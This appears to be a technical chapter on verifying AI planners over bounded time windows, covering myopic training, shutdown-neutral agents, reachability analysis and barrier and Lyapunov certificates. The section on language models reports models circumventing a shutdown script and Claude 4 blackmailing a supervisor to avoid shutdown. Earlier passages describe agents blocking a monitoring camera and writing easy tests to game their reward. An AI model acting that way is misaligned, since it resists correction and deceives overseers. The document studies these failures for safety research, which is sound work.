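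Some learners failed the test when an outer loop trained many of them in parallel and periodically replaced the worst performers with copies of the best. A learner that acted to improve its own next step did better over time, so the loop kept it. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, also failed in some runs without an outer loop. The learners passed when they were rotated among several copies of the environment, so that a learner no longer inherited the results of its own earlier actions.

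An operator can create such a loop without any machine learning. Suppose a company runs several planners for 30 days at a time, keeps those with the best record over a year and retires the others. Each score may cover only one 30-day window, but selecting on the yearly record favours planners whose actions in one window raise their scores in the next. An evaluator should therefore examine how operators choose and update planners as well as the reward function.

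*MONA* (Farquhar et al., 2025) shortens the incentive much further. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an early action for the reward it helps to earn later. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, credits each action only for the reward at that same step. That reward includes an overseer's judgement of how good the action looks for the future, so the agent can still learn to act sensibly over longer tasks.

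In one experiment, a language model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Ordinary training taught it to write easy tests that its own code could pass. In another, an agent in a simple grid world is supposed to push one box into a hole while monitored by a camera, and ordinary training taught it to block the camera and push in more boxes. In both cases the method prevented the agent from learning to use an early step to set up a later cheat. However, the only long-term strategies an agent can learn under this method are those whose value the overseer recognises.

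The overseer's approval can also penalize the planner before H for harm that comes later. An overseer who sees that the bearing service is missing can mark the plan down by more than the four hours it gains, and a planner that values nothing after day 30 will then service the bearing. If the overseer doesn't notice, or doesn't know how long a bearing lasts, the planner has the same incentive to skip the service as before.

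### Agents that are neutral about how long they run

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2025) proposes leaving the agent's goals largely open but removing its preference about when it shuts down. POST stands for Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories. A *trajectory* is a possible life of the agent, and its length is the time until shutdown. The agent may prefer one ten-hour life to another, but it has no preference between a ten-hour life and a twenty-hour one, however good or bad either is.

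Here, an agent prefers X to Y if it always picks X over Y, and lacks a preference if it picks between them at random. Thornley argues that, with some further conditions, an agent that lacks a preference between different lengths of life will be *neutral*, meaning it will never give up anything it values to make one length of life more likely than another. Resisting shutdown almost always takes time, energy or computing power that the agent could have used for its goals, so a neutral agent doesn't resist, even if all it wants is to make paperclips.

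This applies the cost test again, to a single kind of later effect. The agent could still have a reason to use the gap for other effects, because it may still have preferences about everything except how long it runs. Thornley wants neutral agents to make long-term investments, and in one of his examples such an agent gives up $1 now for $3 later. The condition doesn't stop an agent from leaving the pump unserviced or preferring a life that ends with a factory still running.

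Neutrality also removes a reason for good behaviour. In Thornley's *Work or Steal* example, an agent can earn $1 honestly or steal $2, and it will earn another $100 if nobody shuts it down first. It has a 99 per cent chance of reaching the $100 if it works and a 1 per cent chance if it steals. The expected totals are $100 for working and $3 for stealing, yet the neutral agent steals, because stealing yields $1 more whether or not it is shut down early. A threat to end a deployment early does not deter such an agent, which likewise has no reason to pressure the people who decide about renewal. Thornley replies that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to dislike theft. This works for harms that retraining comes in time to prevent.

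Successors also complicate this judgement. Thornley notes that an agent that copies itself produces neutral copies, while making a capable helper that isn't neutral would require a separate training process, which people are more likely to notice. In another of his examples, a coin toss decides whether the agent's last step will earn $0 or $3, and in the $3 case somebody will probably shut it down first. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that resists shutdown only in the $3 case. This raises the chance of a full-length life with the $3 from 10 to 40 per cent. Average earnings among full-length lives rise from $2.50 to about $3.33, and earnings in shorter lives stay the same, so a neutral agent builds the robot if it costs nothing. Thornley expects the cost of such devices to make the problem rare. A judge can check for it by looking for any automatic arrangement that depends on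 information that arrives later.

To train the behaviour, Thornley and colleagues put simple agents in small grids with coins to collect and a button that delays the end of the run. The agents repeat the same grid many times. The reward for each coin is

> λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where c is the coin's value, m is the most that an agent could collect in a run of the chosen length, i is the number of the current run, k is the number of available lengths and N counts how often the agent has already chosen this length. The constant λ, 0.9 in the main experiment, is less than 1, so the reward shrinks each time the agent repeats a length. The agent can't tell which run it is in, so the best it can do is to choose the length at random and then collect as much as possible.

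Ten agents trained with this reward averaged 0.995 on a measure of how randomly they chose between the two lengths, where 1 is an even split and 0 is always the same choice. Ten agents trained with an ordinary reward averaged 0.199. Given the length they chose, agents trained with this reward collected 90.0% of the available coins, and the ordinary agents collected 93.6%.

Thorstad objects that this second measure leaves out the real loss. If pressing the button gives access to a thousand more coins, a neutral agent still declines half the time, and when it does, it gets a perfect mark for collecting everything within the shorter run. The loss grows without limit as the number of extra coins increases. For an agent with a fixed window, some of this loss is intended, since the operator doesn't want the agent to extend its own deployment, however much it could earn.

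### Evidence from language models

Most of the recent evidence comes from language models, and much of it concerns shutdown. Thorstad reviews an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut them down. Three models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got around the script and went on solving problems in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that the instruction took priority over everything else reduced its rate to 2 per cent.

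These models could have resisted shutdown without having a goal that extended past the verified window, because the shutdown would have interrupted their task. Researchers at Google DeepMind repeated the experiment with three leading models and a clearer request that explained how to shut down, and the resistance disappeared. The models also didn't resist when told that the shutdown would wipe them out and make way for a more capable system. A model that valued its own survival would have had more reason to resist in that version, so the result is evidence against such a goal in those models.

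In another experiment, Anthropic's Claude 4 resisted shutdown. Testers gave it fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. A planner whose window closed at 5 p.m. and which gave no weight to later outcomes would have gained nothing from the threat. Thorstad accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, but he doesn't think a few artificial tasks show that future systems will resist when the result would be a catastrophe. By the same standard, the DeepMind result is weak evidence that future systems will comply.

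A more direct way to detect a preference about running time is to test whether a model will give something up to change how long it runs. *Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice*, updated in October 2026, uses Thornley's method on four open language models with between 8 and 20 billion parameters. In one of its test prompts, a model has to write a legal summary and has a 35 per cent chance of getting the longer of two running times. It can put effort into raising this chance to 75 per cent, but its summary will then score two points lower whichever running time it gets. Doing so raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, because the longer time allows a much better summary, but a model that is neutral about running time still declines.

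Before this training, the models nearly always picked the same running time when given the same choice again. On the randomness measure, the untrained models scored 0.03 to 0.23 and the trained ones 0.65 to 0.88. In both sample prompts, the longer run allowed better work, so a preference for it may only be a preference for a higher score. The trained models were also less likely to give something up to influence their shutdown than models that had the same training with an ordinary reward. The difference was 5 to 20 percentage points, and 17 to 27 points when the benefit of doing so was small. Earlier results for language models had partly reflected the order in which the prompts listed the options, so the researchers randomised the order and ran the experiments again.

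A judge can adapt this design to a particular planner by offering it a plan that affects only what happens after H. The judge makes the planner give up progressively more inside the window to choose that plan, and records the point at which it stops choosing it. A planner that still chooses the plan when nothing inside the window could make up for the loss has a goal that extends beyond the window. Refusal is weaker evidence that the planner has no such goal, because its choice in a described scenario may differ from what it does when it controls the pump.

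## Choosing the length of the window

An operator who worries about harm after the window can try making the window longer. The proof then covers more of a plan's consequences, but each extra step takes computing time and relies on the world model's predictions further into the future. The window must be long enough for the check to reveal the harm while it can still be prevented. The verifier's speed and the model's accuracy limit how long the window can be, and sometimes the longest possible window is too short to reveal the harm in time.

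### The shortest useful window for a car

A car moving at speed v, with brakes that can decelerate it at a rate a, needs v²/(2a) metres to stop. At constant speed, it covers that distance in v/(2a) seconds. The car must therefore start braking at least v/(2a) seconds before the predicted crash to avoid it, and a verifier with a shorter window detects the crash too late.

The verifier also checks only at intervals. If Δ is the time between checks, the last check before the point of no return may come almost Δ seconds before it, and the crash must already be inside the window at that check. This gives

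> H ≥ v/(2a) + Δ

With braking of 5 m/s², the minimum window is the interval plus 2 seconds at 20 m/s, and the interval plus 3 seconds at 30 m/s. If the brakes respond late, the designer must add that delay too.

In the earlier example, the car was 50 m from the wall at 20 m/s, so it would crash after 2.5 seconds. The point of no return came at 0.5 seconds. A verifier with a 2-second window that checks once a second would pass the plan at the start, because the crash is outside the window. One second later, it would find the crash 1.5 seconds ahead and reject the plan, but the car could no longer stop in time. A 3-second window would have included the crash at the first check.

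The formula holds for plans that keep a constant speed. A plan that brakes too gently delays the crash and so needs a longer window. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s and is 40 m from the wall, which is exactly its stopping distance at full braking of 5 m/s². If the planner brakes at 4.5 m/s² instead, the car hits the wall after about 3.04 seconds. Full braking can prevent the crash only if it starts now, but a 3-second window ends too early to include the crash. As the planned braking approaches 5 m/s², the time to the crash approaches v/a, or 4 seconds. A verifier that has to judge any plan the car could follow at up to 20 m/s therefore needs a window of 4 seconds plus the interval.

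### Plans with no stopping distance

The formula works because the car has one harm and one remedy, and the designer can measure both v and a. An open-ended AI planner that writes software, signs agreements and advises people can cause many kinds of harm, each with its own delay. The judge would need to know the longest delay between the point of no return and the harm across everything the planner might do. A loan contract gives a date, but the harm from a published software package or a false report about a relief valve may have no latest date. The remedies also depend on what other people notice and do, and nobody has a measurement of that comparable to the car's braking rate.

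A judge can still work out a minimum window length for each harm on a list. For example, if the planner drains the reservoir at 15 units a day, the town runs short on day 11, and the operators can prevent any shortage by stopping releases at the end of day 6. If they check the plan every evening against a model that includes the dry spell, a 5-day window is long enough, because the check on day 6 covers days 7 to 11. A single 10-day check at the start misses the shortage on day 11.

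A planner that released a little less could postpone the shortage to day 20. The 5-day check would then find it on the evening of day 15, after the inflow has stopped. A minimum window calculated for one plan can therefore be too short for another plan that causes the same harm.

### How long the world model holds

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that AI systems should come with quantitative safety guarantees based on a world model. They give a simple bound on how model error weakens a proof over n steps. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. It is then right at all n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, and if it is right throughout, the proved property holds in the real world. With ε = 0.001, the bound falls as follows:

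| Steps in the window | Probability that the property holds is at least |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 |

These figures are lower limits on how often the system will be safe. The actual rate may be higher, because errors in the model can be harmless and a system can stay safe by luck. But at 10,000 steps, the proof alone gives almost no reason to expect safety.

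Multiplying the probabilities also requires that ε limit the chance of an error at each step given no earlier errors. If the errors can be related in any way, the guaranteed minimum probability of making no errors in n steps is only 1 − nε, which reaches zero at 1,000 steps when ε = 0.001.

The bound can conflict with the minimum window. Suppose the car's controller and the verifier both run every 0.1 seconds, with ε = 0.001 per step. At 20 m/s, the car needs a window of 2.1 seconds, or 21 steps, even for constant-speed plans. The bound for 21 steps is about 0.979. An operator who insists on a bound of 0.99 can have only 10 steps, or one second. No window satisfies both requirements, so the operator has to improve the model, fit better brakes or slow the car to 9 m/s.

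The error rate may also rise during the window. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the situations an AI system meets to change over long periods, partly because powerful AI will itself create new ones. In one of their examples, drivers become more aggressive around self-driving cars after getting used to them. They raise this as a problem for guarantees based on testing, but a world model that assumes drivers never change has the same weakness. A value of ε measured in the first week may not hold in the tenth.

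### What each further step costs

Most tools that verify a neural controller over several steps use *reachability analysis*, which calculates a set containing every state the system could be in. The tool proceeds as follows:

1. It starts with the set of all allowed starting states.
2. It passes this set through the network, layer by layer, to find a set containing every action the network could choose.
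3. It uses the equations of motion to find every state the system could pass through before the controller acts again.
4. It tests whether any of these states are unsafe.
5. It takes the states possible at the end of the period as the new starting set and repeats the process until step H.

The exact sets usually have complicated curved shapes, so the tool encloses them in simpler ones. The enclosure includes some states that the system can't reach, and the next step treats them as reachable.

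The tool can also fail to track how the action depends on the state. Suppose a state x lies between −1 and 1, the controller chooses the action −0.5x, and the next state is x plus the action. The true range halves at every step. A crude tool that stores only the action's range, −0.5 to 0.5, may pair the largest state with the largest action, which gives a new range of −1.5 to 1.5. After ten steps the true range is about ±0.001, while the tool's is about ±58.

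Modern tools preserve much of this dependence, but some excess remains. If the calculated set overlaps the unsafe set, the overlap may contain only states the system can't reach, so the tool can't give a verdict even if the controller is safe.

In the 2026 competition described earlier, Sasaki and colleagues ran all the tools on the same hardware. The table gives the computing time for each proof by three of the tools. It leaves out the fourth, immrax, because that tool modeled the controllers as responding continuously instead of at intervals.

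| System | Window | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 5 s | 50 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Cart on a spring | 20 s | 20 | 9 s | 2.9 s | 66 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 1 s | 20 | no verdict | 67 s | 825 s |
| Four-rotor drone | 5 s | 50 | 33 s | 3,466 s | no verdict |
| Spacecraft docking | 40 s | 40 | no verdict | not reported | no verdict |

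The length of the window in seconds is a poor guide to how long the analysis takes. JuliaReach took over 12 times as long on one second of the double pendulum as on 20 seconds of the cart, although both windows contain 20 control steps. The pole balanced on a cart has a control step every 0.02 seconds, so its 10-second window contains 500 steps. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that this high frequency makes the over-estimate grow and causes most of the tools to fail. CORA took 227 seconds to prove the version with the reduced starting ranges.

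A tool can limit the excess by splitting the starting set into smaller pieces and verifying each separately. CROWN-Reach split the drone's starting set into 1,024 pieces, which is partly why its proof took almost an hour. JuliaReach could prove the drone safe only for starting ranges one hundredth as wide as the benchmark's. For the docking spacecraft, it succeeded after halving the range of starting speeds. A designer who reports only the horizon of such a proof leaves out the longer computation or narrower starting ranges needed to reach it.

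The designer can also train a controller that is easier to verify. In a navigation task with a 6-second window, CORA took 412 seconds to verify an ordinary controller and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on sets of possible states instead of single points. With the same computing time per check, the designer could check the second controller over a longer window or from a wider range of starting states.

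The tools returned essentially the same verdicts in 2026 as in 2025, although JuliaReach became much faster on several benchmarks. Its proof for the double pendulum had taken 40 minutes the year before. None of the networks has more than a thousand neurons, whereas the language models in the previous section's experiments have billions of parameters.

### Looking ahead in Atari games

The shields that Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues built for Atari games in 2021 avoided over-estimates by running the game itself forward. The researchers first tested seven trained players on 43 safety properties, from 30 starting positions each. A player satisfied a property from every start in only 72 of the 301 combinations of player and property, and all seven players violated 24 of the properties.

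Before each move, the shield simulates the moves that the player would make on its own. If they stay safe for H steps, the player goes ahead. Otherwise, the shield goes back and tries other sequences, then picks the action the player ranks highest among those that begin a safe path. This takes little computation as long as the player's own choices are safe, because the shield needs the exponential search described earlier only when they aren't.

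Looking three steps ahead was enough to fix the violations that the researchers considered simple. The five-step shield enforced all the shallow properties but had no effect on many others. With or without the shield, 26 of the 43 properties failed in every run for a player trained with DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning, and 21 did for a player trained with IQN, a newer method.

*Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) describes a later method that looks further ahead without simulating more steps. It replaces the game with a learned world model and adds learned *safety critics*, which estimate the harm likely to follow from a given state. The shield can then reject a path that is safe up to step H but is predicted to lead to harm afterwards. This could catch a slow harm such as the missed throw in Bowling, but only if the critic has learned to predict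 it from its early signs. The check up to step H also becomes probabilistic instead of exact, because the learned model can be wrong.

### When a finite check becomes a full proof

For a system with finitely many states, a window that reaches a completeness threshold covers all time. *Computational challenges in bounded model checking* (Clarke, Kroening and colleagues, 2005) defines a completeness threshold as a number of steps such that, if no run up to that length violates the specification, no longer run does either.

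Consider a machine with five states. It starts off, then warms up, becomes ready, runs, cools and turns off again. A quick start can also take it directly from off to running. The fewest steps needed to reach each state are:

| State | Fewest steps from off |
|---|---|
| Off | 0 |
| Warming up | 1 |
| Running | 1 |
| Ready | 2 |
| Cooling | 2 |

A check of all runs of up to two steps covers every state the machine can reach. If none of those states is unsafe, the machine is safe forever, so 2 is a completeness threshold. If the cooling state were unsafe because coolant leaks, a one-step check would miss it.

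A specification that something must eventually happen can require a longer check. For such a specification, the engineer uses the *recurrence diameter*, the length of the longest path that visits no state twice. The longest such path from off goes to warming up, ready, running and then cooling, which takes four steps.

The threshold can be very large even for a system with a short description. A 40-bit counter that starts at zero and adds one at each step takes about 1.1 trillion steps to reach its highest value. If only that value is unsafe, every shorter check passes. In general, the threshold can grow exponentially with the number of state variables.

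Finding the smallest threshold is at least as hard as determining whether the system is safe, because the threshold is zero if the system is safe and the length of the shortest violation if it isn't. Engineers instead calculate a larger number from the graph of states, but that can also be hard. Nobody knows an efficient general method for finding the longest path without repeated states, and the graph itself may be too large to write down.

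Some specifications need even more steps than the longest path without repeats. According to *On the magnitude of completeness thresholds in bounded model checking* (2012), the thresholds for specifications that a finite automaton can check are either linear or exponential.

A program that accepts data of any size has infinitely many states, so these graph measures are generally infinite. *Completeness Thresholds for Memory Safety of Array Traversing Programs* (Reinhard, Fasse and Jacobs, 2023) shows that the program's structure can sometimes still provide a threshold. In one example, a program goes through a list but tries to read two places beyond its current position. For lists of length 0 or 1, the loop never runs, so a check limited to those lengths finds no error. At length 2 and every greater length, the program reads past the end of the list, so checking any one of those lengths is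 enough to cover them all.

In a companion paper, Reinhard and colleagues suggest using such a result to raise the limit on another input. Suppose a verifier has time to check a program for all arrays and all lists of up to ten items. If checking arrays of size 2 is enough to cover every other size, the verifier can check only that size and use the time saved to check longer lists, perhaps up to 15 items. The result then holds for arrays of every size, but the guarantee is still bounded because the lists have a limit.

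## Replacing the window with a proof that covers all time

A check up to the completeness threshold covers all time by following a finite system until it can reach nothing new. *Induction* gets the same result by looking one step ahead. The engineer looks for a set of states, S, that meets three conditions:

1. Every allowed start is in S.
2. S contains no unsafe state.
3. From every state in S, under the policy and every allowed disturbance, the next state is also in S.

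The system starts in S, which contains no unsafe states. S is an invariant set, meaning that a system in S at one step is still in S at the next. The system therefore never reaches an unsafe state, however long it runs. The verifier checks only one step ahead, but it has to do so from every state in S, including states the system may never reach.

Suppose the 40-bit counter from the previous section goes up by two at each step, and one particular odd number is unsafe. A bounded check would have to follow the counter for about 550 billion steps to cover all its values. A short proof shows that the counter never leaves the set of even numbers, so it never reaches the unsafe one. The counter starts at zero, adding two to an even number gives another even number, and the counter returns to zero when it overflows.

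The states that a specification allows don't usually form an invariant set, because from some of them a violation can no longer be avoided. To satisfy condition 3, the engineer has to leave those states out of S.

Every safe system has at least one suitable set, the set of all states it can reach, but this set may be too complicated to write down. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) describes Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which works backwards from the unsafe states to find the largest set in which a controller can keep the system safe. It computes this set on a grid over all states, so the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 grid points per variable, a system with two variables needs 10,000 points and one with six needs a trillion.

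### k-induction

Induction can fail on a safe system because of states that the system never reaches. Suppose the five-state machine from the previous section also has a factory-test state that leads directly to overheating but can't be reached from any other state. If S is "every state except overheating", condition 3 fails because the factory-test state is in S but the state that follows it, overheating, isn't.

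In *k-induction*, the engineer checks that the first k states of every run are safe, and that any k safe states in a row lead to another safe state. The machine passes with k = 2 because it can overheat only from the factory-test state, and no safe state can come before that one. If the machine could stay in the factory-test state for any number of steps, the proof would fail for every k, unless the engineer also required the k states to be different.

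The check on the first k states is bounded, but it can be long. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) uses k = 50,000 in one proof. A larger k allows a coarser division of the state space in the rest of the proof.

### Barrier certificates

A *barrier certificate* describes the invariant set with a function. Prajna and Jadbabaie introduced the idea in 2004. Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, give the conditions for a system that changes continuously. The function B assigns a number to each state x, such that:

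> B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state
>
> B(x) ≤ 0 for every allowed start
>
> dB/dt < 0 at every state where B(x) = 0

To calculate dB/dt, the engineer multiplies the slope of B in each variable by the rate at which that variable changes, then adds the results. This requires the equations of motion but not their solution, so nobody has to predict where the system will be after an hour.

A system that starts where B ≤ 0 would have to pass through B = 0 to reach an unsafe state, where B > 0. It can't cross, because B is falling wherever B = 0.

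A system that moves in steps can cross B = 0 without landing on it, so the engineer must show that from every state with B ≤ 0, the next state also has B ≤ 0.

### Lyapunov functions

A *Lyapunov function* proves that a system settles down. It applies to a system with an equilibrium, a state in which the system stays if nothing disturbs it. If the equilibrium is at the origin, the function V must satisfy:

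> V(0) = 0
>
> V(x) > 0 at every other state
>
> dV/dt < 0 at every other state

V behaves like the energy of a pendulum with friction, which falls until the pendulum hangs still. Runs that start close enough to the equilibrium stay near it and approach it over time.

These conditions alone don't guarantee safety. Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020) note in *Neural Lyapunov Control* that the system can move far away before it comes back. For example, if V = x² + 100y² and the system starts at x = 0, y = 1, then V starts at 100. The system could move to x = 9.9, y = 0 while V falls to about 98. If every state with x beyond 5 in either direction is unsafe, the engineer can use only the set where V is below 25. That set contains no unsafe state, and the system can't leave it because V keeps falling. The set must also lie entirely inside the region where the engineer has checked the conditions. The start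 at y = 1 is outside the set, so the proof doesn't cover it.

A barrier certificate needs no equilibrium and doesn't show that the system will return to one. A Lyapunov function is stronger evidence for a judge concerned with the state a planner leaves behind, because it shows that the system returns towards a known state after a disturbance.

### A barrier function for the car

Let d be the car's distance from the wall, v its speed and a its maximum braking rate. Its stopping distance is v²/(2a), so the distance to spare is

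> h = d − v²/(2a)

Here, safe states have h ≥ 0, so h corresponds to −B. If the car touches the wall while moving, d is zero and v is positive, so h is negative. The set h ≥ 0 therefore contains no unsafe state.

Under full braking, d falls at rate v and v falls at rate a. The rate of change of h is

> dh/dt = −v + (v/a) × a = 0

The distance to spare stays constant until the car stops, and the car then stays where it is. If h ≥ 0 when full braking begins, the car never hits the wall. The planner can choose any action while h is positive, as long as the car brakes fully when h reaches zero.

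At 50 m and 20 m/s, with braking of 5 m/s², h is 50 − 40 = 10 m. If the car holds its speed, h falls by 20 m every second and reaches zero after half a second, the point of no return found earlier. At the end of the 2-second window, h is −30 m if the car holds its speed and still 10 m if it brakes. The bounded check passed both plans, but checking the sign of h at the end of the window distinguishes them.

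Because h is constant under full braking, it meets only the weaker condition dh/dt ≥ 0 on the boundary. Cohen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Filtering with an Infinite Number of Constraints*, explain that this is enough if the system's motion varies smoothly enough with its state and h has a nonzero slope at every boundary state. The second requirement rules out cases like h = x³ with a point moving left at constant speed. At x = 0 the slope of h is zero, so dh/dt is zero and the condition holds, but the point still moves on to negative x, where h is negative. The car's h doesn't have this problem because its slope with respect to d is never zero.

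A controller that acts at intervals must brake before h reaches zero. Schoellig and colleagues describe a *safety filter* that changes the planner's action as little as possible while limiting how fast h may fall. Suppose the controller acts every 0.1 seconds and h may fall by at most 10 per cent per step. With h at 10 m, holding a speed of 20 m/s would reduce h by 2 m, twice the limit. The filter brakes at about 2.5 m/s², which reduces h by 1 m. The filter needs only the present state and the next one, whereas the previous section's verifier needed a window of over 4 seconds to check every plan the car might follow.

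For most systems, nobody can write down such a function by hand.

### Training a network as the certificate

Researchers often look for certificates among polynomials, but this limits the systems they can handle, and some stable systems have no polynomial Lyapunov function at all. Chang and colleagues instead trained a neural network as the Lyapunov function, and trained the controller along with it:

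1. They start with a controller that works near the equilibrium, where the equations of motion are almost linear, and a network V with random weights.
2. A training program samples 500 or 1,000 states and adjusts the controller and V together to reduce a penalty. The penalty is the average of max(0, −V(x)) + max(0, dV/dt) over the samples, plus V(0)². A true Lyapunov function has a penalty of zero.
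3. A solver searches the whole region for a *counterexample*, a state that violates one of the conditions.
4. If the solver finds any, the program adds them to the samples and trains again.
5. The process ends when the solver proves that no counterexample exists.

A penalty of zero on the samples is not a proof, because a violation may lie between them. The proof comes entirely from the final search, so the training doesn't have to be rigorous. Because of its small numerical tolerance, the solver may report a counterexample that isn't real, but this only adds an unnecessary sample. The solver is reliable when it reports that no counterexample exists.

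For a pendulum, described by its angle and angular velocity, they verified the conditions up to a distance of 6 from the upright position. The best polynomial method gave a stable region less than 2 across. For a two-link robot with four variables, they verified the conditions only up to a distance of 0.5. Training took about 235 times as long as for the pendulum, and the solver's search took about 760 times as long. To avoid numerical problems in the solver, they had to relax the conditions slightly for this robot and for a six-variable model of a hovering aircraft, so those two results are slightly weaker than the theorem requires.

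The search leaves out a small ball around the equilibrium, where V and its rate of change are too close to zero for the solver to handle. For the two-link robot, the ball has a radius of 0.1. The omission doesn't weaken the safety claim if the ball lies well inside the invariant set, because the system would have to leave the set by crossing its boundary, where V is falling.

Later work kept the loop but changed its parts. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) also tried training directly against the worst violation the verifier could find. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes the same loop for barrier certificates and remarks that pairing an imprecise learner with a formal verifier is odd but works well on many problems.

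A judge should check how the process stopped. In *Neural-NPV Control* (2026), the first stage of training ends when fewer than 1 per cent of sampled states violate the condition and the store of counterexamples stops growing. This is a sensible way to find a candidate, but only a completed search for counterexamples that finds none proves that the candidate works everywhere in the region.

Verifiers also need a region with a simple shape. The tool α,β-CROWN, described by Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, checks conditions over a box, while the invariant set usually has curved sides. Requiring V to fall everywhere in the box is often too strict, because the system may not be stable in the corners. Li and colleagues instead check that every state x in the box meets at least one of these conditions:

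- V(x) is at least ρ, a chosen limit.
- V falls by at least a fraction κ at the next step, and the next state is in the box.

The states in the box with V below ρ then form an invariant set. To check the conditions, the tool calculates a guaranteed bound on them over the whole box. If the bound is too loose to show whether the conditions hold, the tool splits the box in two and checks each half. It can process tens of thousands of pieces at once. If it runs out of time, it returns no verdict.

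Random sampling becomes less useful as the number of variables grows. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) notes that the stable region then takes up a vanishing share of the box. For illustration, a circle that just fits inside a square fills 79 per cent of it, but in ten dimensions a ball fills only 0.25 per cent of the cube around it. The method therefore searches for useful samples and enlarges the box as training proceeds.

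A failed check can mean that the certificate is wrong or that the test was too strict. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for a certificate to be valid when it is a ReLU network, a common type, so its algorithm can also prove that a proposed certificate is invalid.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Kranzlmüller and colleagues removed the loop. Their training program passes whole sets of states through the network instead of single samples, and encloses the results in the same way as the reachability tools described earlier. The penalty covers every state, so no separate check is necessary once it reaches zero. They tested the method on 13 systems with two to nine variables and obtained a valid certificate in all ten runs on each system.

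Alavi and colleagues handled far larger systems by requiring them to be *monotone*, meaning that raising any part of the state or input never lowers any part of the next state. In their traffic model, for example, adding cars to one section of road never leaves fewer cars on any section a step later. Raising a variable must also never make an unsafe state safe, a condition that holds if "unsafe" means "more than 40 cars on some section".

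Under these conditions, they can use a certificate that also never falls when a variable rises. They divide the state space into boxes and test only the lowest and highest corners of each. If the certificate is low enough one step after the highest corner, it is low enough one step after every other state in the box. For a network of 13,659 oscillators laid out like a power grid, they needed only 13,666 simulator samples. Splitting each variable's range in just two would give 2¹³⁶⁵⁹ boxes.

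| Source | System | Variables | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kranzlmüller and colleagues | "Exponential" benchmark | 2 | 19 s |
| Kranzlmüller and colleagues | "Peruffo" benchmark, linear | 8 | 1.0 s |
| Kranzlmüller and colleagues | "Ratschan" benchmark | 9 | 1.1 s |
| Alavi and colleagues | Motorway traffic | 1,000 | 542 s |
| Alavi and colleagues | Ribosome flow in a cell | 1,000 | 14,113 s |
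| Alavi and colleagues | Oscillators in a power-grid layout | 13,659 | 787 s |

The traffic proof shows that the density on each section never exceeds 40 if every section starts at a density of up to 5, for any inflow between 0 and 7.5. The oscillators start at angles of up to 11.25 degrees and become unsafe above 22.5 degrees. For the traffic model, the two rival methods either failed to finish within 12 hours or ran out of memory.

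The number of variables is a poor guide to difficulty. The two-variable benchmark took Kranzlmüller and colleagues about 17 times as long as the nine-variable one. Their times also come from networks and settings that suited each system. With other choices, the success rate on a four-variable linear system fell as low as 30 per cent, and the simplest network never produced a certificate for the two-variable benchmark.

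Alavi and colleagues argue that monotonicity is only a mild restriction, because any system can be made part of a larger monotone one. But the larger system can include behaviour that the original doesn't have, so a proof about the larger system may fail even when the original is safe. The method suits networks of similar parts that push each other in the same direction, and a planner that negotiates contracts and writes software is not obviously such a network.

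### How randomness brings the horizon back

A safety proof can still cover all time if disturbances have a fixed limit. Suppose V falls by at least a fraction κ at each step and a disturbance can raise it by at most ν. If V starts at or below ρ, it is at most (1 − κ)ρ + ν one step later, which is no more than ρ as long as ν ≤ κρ. With ρ = 10 and κ = 0.1, V stays at or below 10 forever, even if a disturbance raises it by up to 1 at every step.

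Random disturbances may have no such limit, so engineers use a certificate that bounds the probability of harm. Let B be at least 0 everywhere, at least 1 in every unsafe state and at most η at the start. Suppose that from any safe state, B rises by at most c per step on average. Then

> probability of harm by step T ≤ η + cT

To prove this, suppose each run stops at its first unsafe state, or at step T if it has stayed safe. The average value of B when the runs stop is at most η + cT, because it starts at no more than η and rises by at most c in each of at most T steps. B is at least 1 in every run that ended in harm and never less than 0 in the others, so the share of runs that ended in harm can't be larger than this average.

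With η = 0.001 and c = 0.00001, the bound grows as follows:

| Steps | Probability of harm is at most |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.011 |
| 10,000 | 0.101 |
| 50,000 | 0.501 |
| 100,000 | 1.001 |

At 100,000 steps the bound is useless because it is at least 1, which is true of any probability. A controller that acts ten times a second takes that many steps in under three hours. An operator who accepts a 1 per cent risk can use the certificate for only 900 steps, or 90 seconds. Although the certificate's conditions include no time horizon, its guarantee is time-bounded.

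If c is zero, the bound is η for every T, so it holds for all time. B is then a *supermartingale*, a random quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its present value. Such a certificate can exist when the system eventually settles where the noise can't make it unsafe.

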